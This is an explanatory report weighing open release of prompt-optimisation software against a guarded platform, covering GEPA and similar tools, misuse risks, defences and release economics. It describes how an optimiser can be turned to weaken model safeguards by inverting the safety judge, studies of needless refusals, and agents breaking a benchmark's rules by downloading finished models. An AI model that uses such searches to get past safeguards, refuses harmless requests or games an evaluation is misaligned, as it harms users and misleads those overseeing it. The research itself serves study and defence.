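# Releasing Tools That Automate Prompt Optimisation: Open Code or a Guarded Platform

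## What does a prompt optimiser do, and what can its makers release?

A prompt optimiser is software that rewrites the instructions for a language model to improve the model's score on a chosen measure. The user supplies the measure and some examples of the task. The software then writes new instructions, tries them on the examples and keeps the ones that score well, which saves people from testing wordings by hand. Typical uses are sorting documents, answering questions from a collection of articles and solving mathematics problems. But the measure can be anything a program can compute, so the same software can also be used for harm. Its makers therefore have to decide how others may use it. They can publish the code for anyone to run, keep the code and offer the tool through a service that checks users' requests, or choose something in between.

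### Prompts and models

A prompt is the text that a language model takes as input. When a company builds a product on a model, it usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places ahead of every message a customer types. System prompts are natural to optimise because the company writes one once and uses it thousands of times.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an open-source collection of optimisers, includes two prompts for school mathematics problems that ask for nearly the same thing in similar phrases. Little in the wording indicates which prompt is better, but Llama-3.3-70B solved 37.6% of the problems with the first and 53.8% with the second.

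The target model is the model whose prompt the optimiser is meant to improve. It may be hosted, meaning it runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company. Users send text over the internet and get text back, and the operator can log or refuse requests. It may instead be open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it without the developer's supervision. Prompt optimisers work on both kinds because they only need to send text to the model and read its replies.

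### The loop

Besides the target model, an optimiser needs a second language model, the proposer model, to write new prompts, and a judge to score the results. The judge may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with the correct one, or another language model with a marking scheme. Either way, it implements the objective, the measure the user wants to raise.

1. The target model works through the examples with the current prompt, and the judge scores each output.
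2. The proposer model reads the current prompt along with some of the failures and writes several new candidates.
3. The target model works through the examples again with each candidate, and the judge scores those outputs too.
4. The optimiser keeps the best candidates and returns to step 2 with them, until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

The aim fits in one line of mathematics:

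$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(s, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *s* is a prompt and 𝒮 is the set of all prompts the optimiser could write. Each of the *n* examples has an input *xᵢ*, such as a question, and a note *yᵢ* that the judge needs for marking, such as the correct answer. *M*(*s*, *xᵢ*) is the output of the target model *M* for that input under prompt *s*. The judge *J* turns this output into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Adding up the *n* scores and dividing by *n* gives the average. "Arg max" means "the choice that makes what follows as large as possible", so *s\** is the prompt with the highest average score. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) gives the formula in almost the same form.

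No practical optimiser can be sure of finding *s\**. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*: a prompt can be any string of text, the optimiser cannot look inside the target model to see which change would help, and users tend to have few examples and little money for trial runs. The optimiser therefore returns the best prompt it tried. Optimisers differ mostly in how they use a limited number of trials.

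### An invented example: sorting support tickets

Suppose a shop wants a model to send each customer complaint to one of four queues: billing, delivery, technical faults or account access. Staff have sorted 100 old complaints by hand. The judge gives 1 point if the model picks the same queue as the staff and 0 if it doesn't. The starting prompt contains only the names of the four queues and an instruction to choose one. With this prompt, the model sorts 71 complaints correctly.

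In the first round, the proposer model reads some of the 29 failures. Several are from customers who want refunds for parcels that never arrived. The target model put these under billing, while the staff had put them under delivery. The proposer model writes a few new prompts, and the best one, which includes a rule about refunds for lost parcels, gets 78 right. The second round starts from that prompt and its 22 failures. A new candidate adds a line about customers locked out of their accounts after a failed payment, and gets 84 right. The shop stops there and tests the final prompt on 100 tickets that were not used in the search, and it gets 80 right.

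The 80 is the more reliable figure, for two reasons. The proposer model wrote its rules after reading failures among the first 100 tickets, so some of those rules may fit oddities of that batch. The optimiser also picked the prompt that scored highest on that batch, and a high score can reflect luck as well as quality. Suppose ten candidates would each sort 78% of all future tickets correctly. On any given 100 tickets, their scores would vary by about four points around 78, and if their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 84. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same tickets, so the real effect is usually smaller. The optimiser didn't use the unseen tickets to choose the prompt, so this selection effect doesn't inflate the prompt's score on them.

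Measured results show the same kind of gap. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran an optimiser on five benchmarks and found an average gain of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used to choose the prompt, against 5.2 points on examples held back from the search. When they deliberately fed test questions back into the loop, accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. Small sets of examples are especially unreliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 during the search, then finished 8.34 points apart on 120 unseen examples. Accuracy tends to drop on unseen examples, but not always. In experiments by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, average accuracy on a flower-classification task fell from 98.4% in training to 88.6% on the test, while on a set of logic puzzles it rose from 74.6% to 79.4%.

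Even the 80 deserves some caution. With only 100 tickets, chance alone could move the figure several points either way. To learn how much the search improved the prompt, the shop would also have to run the starting prompt on the same unseen tickets. A net gain can hide many answers that were right before and are now wrong. In one of the comparisons by Mitra and Mahmud, 54 answers changed between right and wrong for a net improvement of eight. The unseen tickets also came from the same shop and the same period. *TextReg* (2026) points out that an optimised prompt may hold up on fresh examples from the same source and still do worse on a related task that has shifted, which might happen here if the shop began to sell something new.

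### GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA

Zehle and colleagues call DSPy arguably the most popular framework in the field. It is an open-source library for building programs out of calls to language models, and it includes about a dozen optimisers. According to DSPy's documentation, a typical optimiser takes the user's program, a scoring function and a few inputs, sometimes only five or ten. Three of these optimisers show how much the search can vary.

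GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and shows the proposer model the full record, including any comments from the judge, such as an error message. The proposer model writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the batch than the one it came from, GEPA adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from those in the pool with the top score on at least one example, even if their average is mediocre. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this selection rule on four tasks. Their method gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, while a version that always rewrote the single best prompt gained 6.05, because it kept refining one idea and stopped improving.

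MIPROv2 builds on the method of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues and assembles prompts from instructions and worked examples. It first runs the program many times and saves the high-scoring attempts as worked examples. Next, the proposer model drafts a range of instructions based on the data and the program's code. Finally, MIPROv2 tests combinations on small batches, and a statistical model uses the scores to predict which combinations are promising. MIPROv2 uses only the judge's numerical score, not its comments.

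SIMBA tries to make a model's results more consistent. By default it takes 32 examples at a time, runs each six times with slight variations, and ranks them by the gap between the best and worst result. A wide gap means the model can do the task, but not reliably. SIMBA then either has the proposer model write a rule from its analysis of those attempts or adds a successful attempt to the prompt as a worked example. DSPy's source code shows that SIMBA makes its final choice using the same examples it searched with, so a user still needs unseen examples to know how good the result is.

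GEPA's makers compared it with MIPROv2 on six tasks, using the hosted model GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score was 53.03 with the starting prompts, 58.67 after optimisation with MIPROv2 and 65.22 with GEPA. DSPy's introduction says a typical simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, but DSPy's selection guide, *Optimizers*, warns that a single run of GEPA or MIPROv2 can cost hundreds of dollars.

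### How prompt optimisation differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the other common way to adapt a model to a task, changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on new examples. Prompt optimisation changes only the text given to the model. Agrawal and colleagues define the general problem as choosing prompts and parameters together, but GEPA keeps the parameters fixed and searches only over prompts.

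Fine-tuning requires either a copy of the parameters or a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service, whereas anyone who can send text to a model can optimise a prompt for it. Prompt optimisation also tends to need fewer attempts at the task. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a method that adjusts parameters by reinforcement learning, on the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task and raised the average score from 45.23 to 48.91. GEPA made about 3,900 attempts on average and reached 54.85, although GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics. These figures again come from GEPA's makers. DSPy also has a tool that alternates between prompt optimisation and fine-tuning.

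Fine-tuning produces a new set of parameters that someone has to store and run, whereas a DSPy optimiser produces a plain text file that a person can open, read and copy into an email.

### What there is to release

A prompt optimiser has up to seven parts that its makers can release, and each is of some use on its own.

| Part | What it contains | What someone could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
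| Paper | A description of the method, often with pseudocode and results | Write a similar optimiser |
| Search code | The program that runs the loop | Run searches, after supplying examples, a judge and access to models |
| Judge | Scoring code, or a marking scheme for a language model | Score outputs by hand or plug it into a different optimiser |
| Starting examples | Inputs, often with correct answers | Test existing prompts, or begin a search on the same task |
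| Optimised prompts | The finished text | Use them at once, with no search |
| Specially trained proposer model | Parameters of a model trained to write prompts | Generate candidates for any loop |
| Hosted service | Access to a running copy of the tool | Obtain optimised prompts without seeing the code |

Not every project has all seven. GEPA and MIPROv2, for instance, call external general-purpose models rather than a specially trained proposer model. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 as the proposer, and DSPy's page on GEPA suggests GPT-5.

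GEPA's makers published a paper that prints the algorithm line by line, put the search code on a public site, and included the full optimised prompts for their test tasks in the paper's appendix. The code and the prompts can be used separately. Anyone who downloads the code has to supply the objective, the examples and the proposer model. A reader can use the prompts without running GEPA, and they may even work on a model for which they weren't optimised. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts entirely on Qwen3 8B, and using them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini raised its average score by 9 points.

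A paper without code is also a partial release. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) set out to use an optimiser called PE2 but found no public implementation, so it used its own procedure inspired by PE2. The resulting optimiser worked, but the paper describes it only as PE2-inspired and does not claim that it matches the original.

The value of each part depends on the task. For the ticket sorter, the judge is a single comparison that anyone could rewrite in a minute. For a tool that grades medical advice, the judge might contain months of work by doctors, and the search code might be the easiest part for others to replace. So a team that wants to release the tool has to decide for each part whether to publish it, share it with selected people or keep it private.

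### Open code and guarded platforms

Most of the debate concerns two arrangements. In the first, the makers publish the search code under a licence that lets anyone download, run and change it. Users run it on their own machines, with a target model and an objective they choose, and the makers never learn what the objective was. Other people can inspect the code, fix its faults and build on it, but they can also remove any checks the makers wrote into it. If the makers later change their minds, they can stop publishing new versions, but they cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

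The second is a guarded platform, a hosted service that runs the tool for users, checks their requests and keeps records, without handing over the code. A user opens an account and submits examples and an objective. If the request passes the checks, the platform runs the search and returns the optimised prompt. The makers can refuse a request, close an account or tighten the rules at short notice. Users have to show the makers their data and purpose, can change only what the platform allows, and lose the tool if the service closes. The platform still has to hand over the optimised prompts, because they are what users come for.

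Gated release and staged release fall between the two. In a gated release, the makers give the code or data itself to applicants they have approved. In a staged release, they publish in steps and use the time between to watch for misuse or prepare defences. A team can also treat each part differently. For example, it could publish the paper and the code on the first day, hold back the optimised prompts until the developer of the target model has seen them, and never release the judge.

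## How can a tool that improves prompts also cause harm?

A prompt optimiser can cause harm because its search works the same way whatever the objective rewards. The user's purpose enters the search formula only through the examples and the judge, *J*. If *J* gives 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, a user can make the optimiser search for unsafe answers by replacing *J* with 1 − *J*, with no other change to the code. The proposer model then receives the safe answers as failures to correct, and the loop runs as before unless that model refuses to take part. An outsider who can tamper with the scores before they reach the optimiser can also misdirect an honest user's search.

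*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) gives an idea of how much the objective matters. It compares two searches over the code that writes a model's prompts and handles its replies. Both used the same software, but one rewarded only accuracy, while the other also rewarded safety and low cost. Half the safety score came from refusing requests that would endanger a particular user, such as a request from someone with hepatitis for help buying alcohol, and half came from helping ordinary users with the same kind of request. The accuracy-only search scored 0.569 for safety and the joint search 0.781. The joint search also had written safety guidance, without which it scored 0.716. The comparison doesn't show whether the accuracy-only search made the model less safe than it was before.

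### Weakening a model's safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the wording of a prompt affects how reliably they refuse. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose prompt optimisers can substantially weaken language models' safeguards, especially those of open-weight models. Attackers can also use models trained specifically to write attacks, but many developers already have a general optimiser installed for ordinary work.

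Shamsi and colleagues, who presented the work at a student research workshop in March 2026, think researchers should study and disclose such weaknesses openly, and that anyone who uses these capabilities in practice needs safeguards, access controls and monitoring. They don't specify whether the controls belong on the optimiser or on the model it targets. The distinction matters for a release decision because a company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious use even when anyone can download the optimiser.

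The finding also gives defenders a reason to use the tool. Many safety tests give a model a fixed list of harmful requests, and Shamsi and colleagues argue that such tests understate the risk from a person who keeps revising the prompt. A developer who runs a prompt search before release is more likely to find a weakness before an attacker does.

### Making permitted output more persuasive

Scams and disinformation campaigns need much the same kind of writing as legitimate tasks such as arguing for a policy, asking for a donation or writing to a customer. Someone could therefore optimise such messages for effect without asking the model for anything it would refuse.

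The damage this could do depends partly on how persuasive models already are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The effects below are shifts in agreement relative to that group.

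| Human persuaders | Background | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | Recruited at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Four world champions among them; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

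The debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose only slightly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under them. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

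In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

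Hackenburg and colleagues do not describe an automated search for persuasive prompts. They told the models to use strategies that had worked best in earlier experiments: providing a lot of information in the political conversations, and concrete facts about what a donation achieves in the charity ones. They adjusted only one part of a prompt by formula, the length target for the constrained AI, which they reset daily so that its average message would match a debater's in length. The results therefore come from frontier models with sensible instructions that people chose, and they don't show how much more persuasive an optimiser could make the models.

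A search scored by real persuasion would be expensive for most people. Participants earned £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £2.80, and the roughly 3,900 attempts of an average GEPA search would cost about £11,000 in pay alone. One person's change of mind is also a noisy score. A language model could judge the attempts for much less, but its scores might not match how real people react. Anyone who already sends messages on a large scale faces a lower cost, because they already receive clicks, replies and payments that can serve as scores.

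Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, partly because the transcripts contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasion model. For a prompt optimiser, the equivalent would be releasing the code and withholding most of the scored examples.

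### Raising a model's abilities after its safety tests

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can do dangerous things. The result depends on the prompts in the test. If someone later finds better prompts, the model may be able to do more than the developer measured, even though its parameters haven't changed.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. Its measure, the "compute-equivalent gain", is how many times as much computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the technique. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and smaller gains on other tests. Asking the model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many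 tests. Neither technique required any training, though both multiplied the computing power needed to produce each answer several times.

Davidson and colleagues calculated these rough figures from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also studied prompting methods in general, and some of the gains are now out of date. Mukherjee and Tanjim note that recent reasoning models write out long chains of thought regardless of the surrounding instructions, so telling such a model to think step by step probably adds much less than it did in 2023.

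More recent studies, from 2025 and 2026, measure the gains from automatic optimisation in test scores. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by about 12 points on average, and the gain in Mitra and Mahmud's tests was about 5 points. Mukherjee and Tanjim's headline results are harder to use here because they combine accuracy, safety and cost in one score, which can rise even if ability does not.

Suppose a developer adds extra protections to any model that scores 60 on a test of a dangerous skill. A model that scored 53 with ordinary prompts would be released without them, and a gain as large as GEPA's would later raise its score past the threshold. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which means the developer switches on protections at a level below the one it considers hazardous. The developer can also run an optimiser before release and treat the optimised score as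 the model's real ability.

The 2025 and 2026 figures come from tests of ordinary skills such as mathematics and answering questions, and the gains on dangerous skills could be larger or smaller. Someone misusing the optimiser would also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check the results of some tasks, but in many fields someone who can't do the task can't judge the result either. The optimiser therefore helps people most when they already have expertise or a ready-made test.

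### Fewer security flaws in generated code

The same search can make models safer. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA to write system prompts that reduce security flaws in code produced by language models. Programmers often accept such code if it runs and passes its tests, but it can still leave a way in for an attacker.

They started from a public catalogue of common software weaknesses and had a model turn 25 of them into innocent requests, such as a request for a web application that looks up user records. For each weakness, they kept 20 requests that led the model under test to write flawed code, and they set half of the total aside for the final test. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the other 250, favouring versions likely to produce flaws, until they had 80,000. GEPA then searched for a system prompt that would prevent the flaws. Semgrep, a program that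 scans code for known patterns of error, graded each piece of code as a pass or a fail, and the proposer model also received the type and line number of each flaw.

When the request named the security weaknesses to avoid, the models still wrote flawed code 23% of the time on average. The requests were chosen because they cause trouble, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. The optimised prompts reduced flaws by up to 48%, with little effect on whether the code passed its tests. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that among programs that passed their tests, an average of 11.8% had flaws with the optimised prompts, compared with 20.1% when the request listed the weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 15.8% to 10.1%.

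Einstein and colleagues also tested the prompts on 203 tasks that were adapted from real programmers' sessions and not used in the search. The share of programs that worked and had no detected flaws rose by up to 13.5%. They report an average search cost of $150 per model, but multiplying their token count by their quoted price gives $750. Either amount is small for a company that sells a coding assistant.

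These tests covered only new Python code written from a single request. They used Semgrep for both the optimisation objective and the final score, so code with flaws that Semgrep can't detect could pass both. Einstein and colleagues also warn that a prompt tuned for one model may not protect another. *PromSec* (2024), which describes an earlier optimiser for secure code, reports that its prompts carried over to other models and programming languages. Because *SecureForge*'s code is open, a developer who doubts that a prompt will carry over can run a new search.

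### Resistance to attack

An optimiser can also search for text that helps a model resist attacks. The two most common kinds of attack are jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model drop its refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes a search that alternates between finding the attack that works best against the current defensive text and revising that text until the model refuses again. The objective rewards refusal under the strongest attack the search can find.

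Several of these defences adjust embeddings instead of words. An embedding is the list of numbers a model converts each piece of its input into, and a developer with access to the model can optimise those numbers directly. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) reports that placing a few optimised embeddings ahead of the input protected models against prompt injection about as well as retraining did, with little loss of usefulness. An application's developer can leave them out when security matters less. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that generates a new defensive embedding for each input. Users of a hosted model can't add such embeddings unless the host supports them.

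How well a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a rule that rewrites users' prompts before the model sees them. Its experiments used a fixed set of attacks by people unaware of the defence. The paper does not claim that the rule withstands an attacker who knows it and searches for new attacks with it in place. A team that publishes an optimised defensive prompt would have to consider that attacker too.

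### Finding needless refusals

A model can also be too cautious. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a "dangerous cake" that would "explode with flavour", which a model may refuse because of two alarming words. The paper presents an optimiser for finding such requests. It rewrites a request in many ways, combines the most promising versions and keeps those most likely to draw a confident refusal. At each stage another model checks that the request is still harmless.

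The search produced a test of 582 harmless requests. On average, nine models refused these requests 85.34% more often, in relative terms, than those in the next-best test. Wu and colleagues also made a training set of 3,000 requests with suitable responses. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on this set had up to 29.85% fewer needless refusals than versions trained on the next-best set, and they report no loss of safety. Their analysis suggested that models refuse harmless requests because they react to sensitive words and neglect the context.

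*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing the system prompt alone can raise or lower a model's refusal rate considerably, and that prompts stressing safety make needless refusals worse. An optimiser whose safety objective rewards only refusals will therefore tend to produce a model that also refuses harmless requests. Mukherjee and Tanjim avoided this by giving equal credit for refusing an unsafe request and for helping with its harmless counterpart.

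### Danger scores and actual harm

The evidence that optimisers can weaken safeguards rests on a danger score from 0 to 1, which a language model gave each answer in the work of Shamsi and colleagues. This judge did not assess whether the answers were correct, so confident instructions that would fail in practice could still score highly. The optimiser also used the judge's scores as its objective, so part of the rise may come from answers that suit that judge's habits, just as the ticket sorter's rules could fit the oddities of one batch. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with the scores. Even if they agreed on all 25, the judge could still be wrong on about one answer in nine.

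Harm would follow only if someone wanted the answer, could not get it as easily elsewhere, acted on it and succeeded. The score measures none of these conditions. An average can also hide a serious problem, because a mean of 0.1 may come from slightly careless answers to every question or from one fully dangerous answer in ten, and the second case is much worse.

The persuasion experiments come closer to measuring real consequences because they recorded what people believed and how much money they gave away. But the stakes were at most £1, the participants had signed up for a study, and no optimiser wrote the prompts. The defensive results are also indirect, because Einstein and colleagues counted Semgrep warnings rather than break-ins, though fewer warnings should mean fewer break-ins.

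Shamsi and colleagues worked in a controlled setting with published test questions, so their results don't show how often people misuse optimisers. That evidence would have to come from incident reports or from the records of companies that host models and tools, since the makers of an openly published optimiser have no such records.

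## How much misuse does withholding the code prevent?

Withholding an optimiser's code prevents misuse only by people who would have used that code and can't find something about as good elsewhere. The relevant risk is therefore the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks the estimate into six steps: the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of building new defences, and the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer. The steps are meant for open-weight models, but they also suit a prompt optimiser.

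### From the threat to the added risk

"Misuse of a prompt optimiser" is too vague to assess, because making a model drop its refusals takes different skills and data from writing better scam messages. The people who might misuse an optimiser also differ. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers on computer systems into six groups: states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. States have large, skilled teams that could write a prompt optimiser themselves. Many thrill seekers have little technical skill and rely on tools that others publish, so withholding the code would probably affect them most.

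The existing risk is what these people can do before the release, such as downloading DSPy's optimisers or rewriting prompts by hand and keeping what works. The existing defences include the refusals that developers train into their models, account monitoring by hosts, spam filters and fraud laws. None of these depends on keeping the optimiser secret. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

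To measure the added risk, the makers would have to run their optimiser and the best public ones on the same harmful objective and compare the results. Shamsi and colleagues found that general-purpose optimisers weakened safeguards, but many developers already have those optimisers, so the finding doesn't show how much risk a new one would add. In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a similar comparison that the start-up Thinking Machines made before it released the open-weight model Inkling. The company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and weapons science. It reported that these versions gave no new help and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

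New defences can also lower the added risk, since a developer can run the published optimiser against its own model and train the model to resist the attacks it finds. How much this helps depends on the misuse. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and they were hard to defend against. A prompt optimiser aimed at a hosted model looks more like the software case. If the target is an open-weight model, defence is harder because nobody can monitor or cut off a private copy.

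### An invented example: 1,000 would-be misusers

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a good prompt optimiser if they had one. If the makers published the code, 600 of these people would end up with a working tool, and the rest would never hear of it or couldn't run it. If the makers withheld the code, 400 would still get an equivalent tool. Withholding it would therefore stop 200 people from misusing such a tool.

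Now suppose that open alternatives and coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) raise the 40% to 58%. Withholding the code then stops only 600 − 580 = 20 people. This result is very sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the true figure were 55%, withholding the code would stop 50 people, two and a half times as many.

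Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps can't settle a release decision, because they don't weigh the risk against the benefits. So suppose there are also 10,000 legitimate users, 60% of whom would have a good optimiser if the makers published the code. Withholding is worthwhile if

$$N\,(p_r - p_w)\,h \;>\; L\,(q_r - q_w)\,b$$

Here *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *pᵣ* is the share of them who get a tool if the code is released, and *p_w* is the share who get one even if it is withheld. *L*, *qᵣ* and *q_w* are the same quantities for legitimate users. The average harm per misuser is *h*, and the average benefit per legitimate user is *b*. The last column of the table gives the break-even point, which is how many times larger *h* must be than *b* for the harm prevented by withholding to equal the benefit lost.

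| If the makers withhold the code | Misusers who still get a tool | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users who still get a tool | Legitimate users lost | Break-even *h*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | 40% | 200 | 40% | 2,000 | 10 |
| Substitutes serve both groups equally | 58% | 20 | 58% | 200 | 10 |
| Substitutes mainly serve misusers | 58% | 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Substitutes mainly serve legitimate users | 45% | 150 | 58% | 200 | 1.3 |

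When good substitutes serve misusers and legitimate users equally well, withholding the code stops a tenth as many of each, so the break-even point stays at 10. Substitutes therefore make the decision matter less, but they don't by themselves make withholding a bad choice. That depends on how many legitimate users there are for each misuser, how much harm a misuser does, and which group can switch more easily.

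Either legitimate users or misusers could find it easier to replace the withheld code. A company may refuse to run unsupported software that a fraudster would use, while a professional programmer can rebuild a tool that a thrill seeker can't. Misusers also vary in how much harm they would do. Withholding the code mostly stops those least able to find another tool, and they may be the ones who would have done the least harm.

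### Open substitutes

Anyone can already download substitutes, such as DSPy's optimisers or the collection from Zehle and colleagues. Users can also set a new objective without the makers' help, as Einstein and colleagues did when they used GEPA to search for prompts that reduce security flaws. It is much less clear how many would-be misusers know about these tools or could run one. Download counts wouldn't settle this because they don't show what people do with the software.

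A substitute may also be worse. In the GEPA paper's comparison, MIPROv2 achieved less than half of GEPA's average gain, so keeping GEPA private would have made a real difference to someone who had only MIPROv2. Developers therefore can't assume that releasing a new optimiser adds no risk just because others are public. The more it outperforms them, the more misuse withholding it could prevent.

### Rebuilding an optimiser from its paper

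If the makers publish a paper but withhold the code, someone can try to rebuild the tool from the paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an effort by Raff in which researchers reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. Coding agents could let less skilled people do this, and several benchmarks measure how well the agents reproduce papers.

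*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) was an early test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research without its code. It gave agents each of 20 papers, along with clarifications from the original authors that an outsider wouldn't normally have. It split each paper into hundreds of small requirements and scored the share that an agent met. The best agent averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had machine-learning doctorates or were studying for them scored 41.4% after 48 hours.

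For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues asked agents to reproduce one central numerical result from each of 100 papers, within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that had released code, data and trained parameters. For papers without released code, the best success rate was 15%. The two groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. The test covered only four models, three of them open-weight, and each made one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests that someone who kept prompting the agent might succeed more often.

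Stronger agents also struggle to reproduce papers. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, tested ten frontier set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59.08% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which gave agents an hour and one graphics processor per task, found that frontier coding agents had much room to improve. Papers on language models were among the hardest.

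One reason a paper can be hard to reproduce without its code is that authors leave out details. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them, and only 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how fast a model learns, made up 26.2% of the gaps. According to *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), authors often skip details because they assume that readers know the earlier work. *Position* (2026), a paper about verifying research, adds that page limits push some details into the code, and that the code sometimes differs from the paper's description. For example, an audit in *ReproBridge* (2026) found a learning rate ten times higher in the code than in the paper.

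These results probably understate how easily someone could rebuild a prompt optimiser for misuse. Most of the tests reward matching the published results, whereas a misuser only needs a tool that works. The PE2-inspired optimiser, for instance, worked without being claimed to match the original. A method like GEPA also needs no model training, and its builder can check constantly whether the scores are rising. Someone who doesn't know the original batch size can try a few values. For a simple search loop, withholding the code while publishing the paper is unlikely to stop a competent programmer for long. It could still stop someone who can't tell whether an agent's program is broken.

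### Rebuilding a trained component

Some optimisers may depend on a specially trained proposer model, which is harder to replace than a search loop. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether agents can train models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions well, and asked them to raise its score on a chosen test. Each agent had ten hours on one powerful graphics processor and could choose its own data and methods.

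In the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the base models' official versions, which their own developers had trained to follow instructions. The abstract for the conference version gives a higher score of 27.9% for the best agent. Scores have risen quickly since then. Clark reports 34.1% for Claude Opus 5, 41.8% for Claude Fable 5, and 44.7% for Opus 5 inside Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology. On one of the base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.81% for the developer's own version.

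These agents didn't have to follow a particular paper, and each training run targeted a single public test, so the scores don't show that an agent could recreate a private proposer model. They do suggest that withholding a small trained model offers less protection than it did a year ago. Rank and colleagues estimate that the processors for one ten-hour run cost up to about $30. They also found agents downloading finished models instead of training their own. That breaks the benchmark's rules, but someone planning misuse who found a suitable model online would have no reason to train another.

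### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

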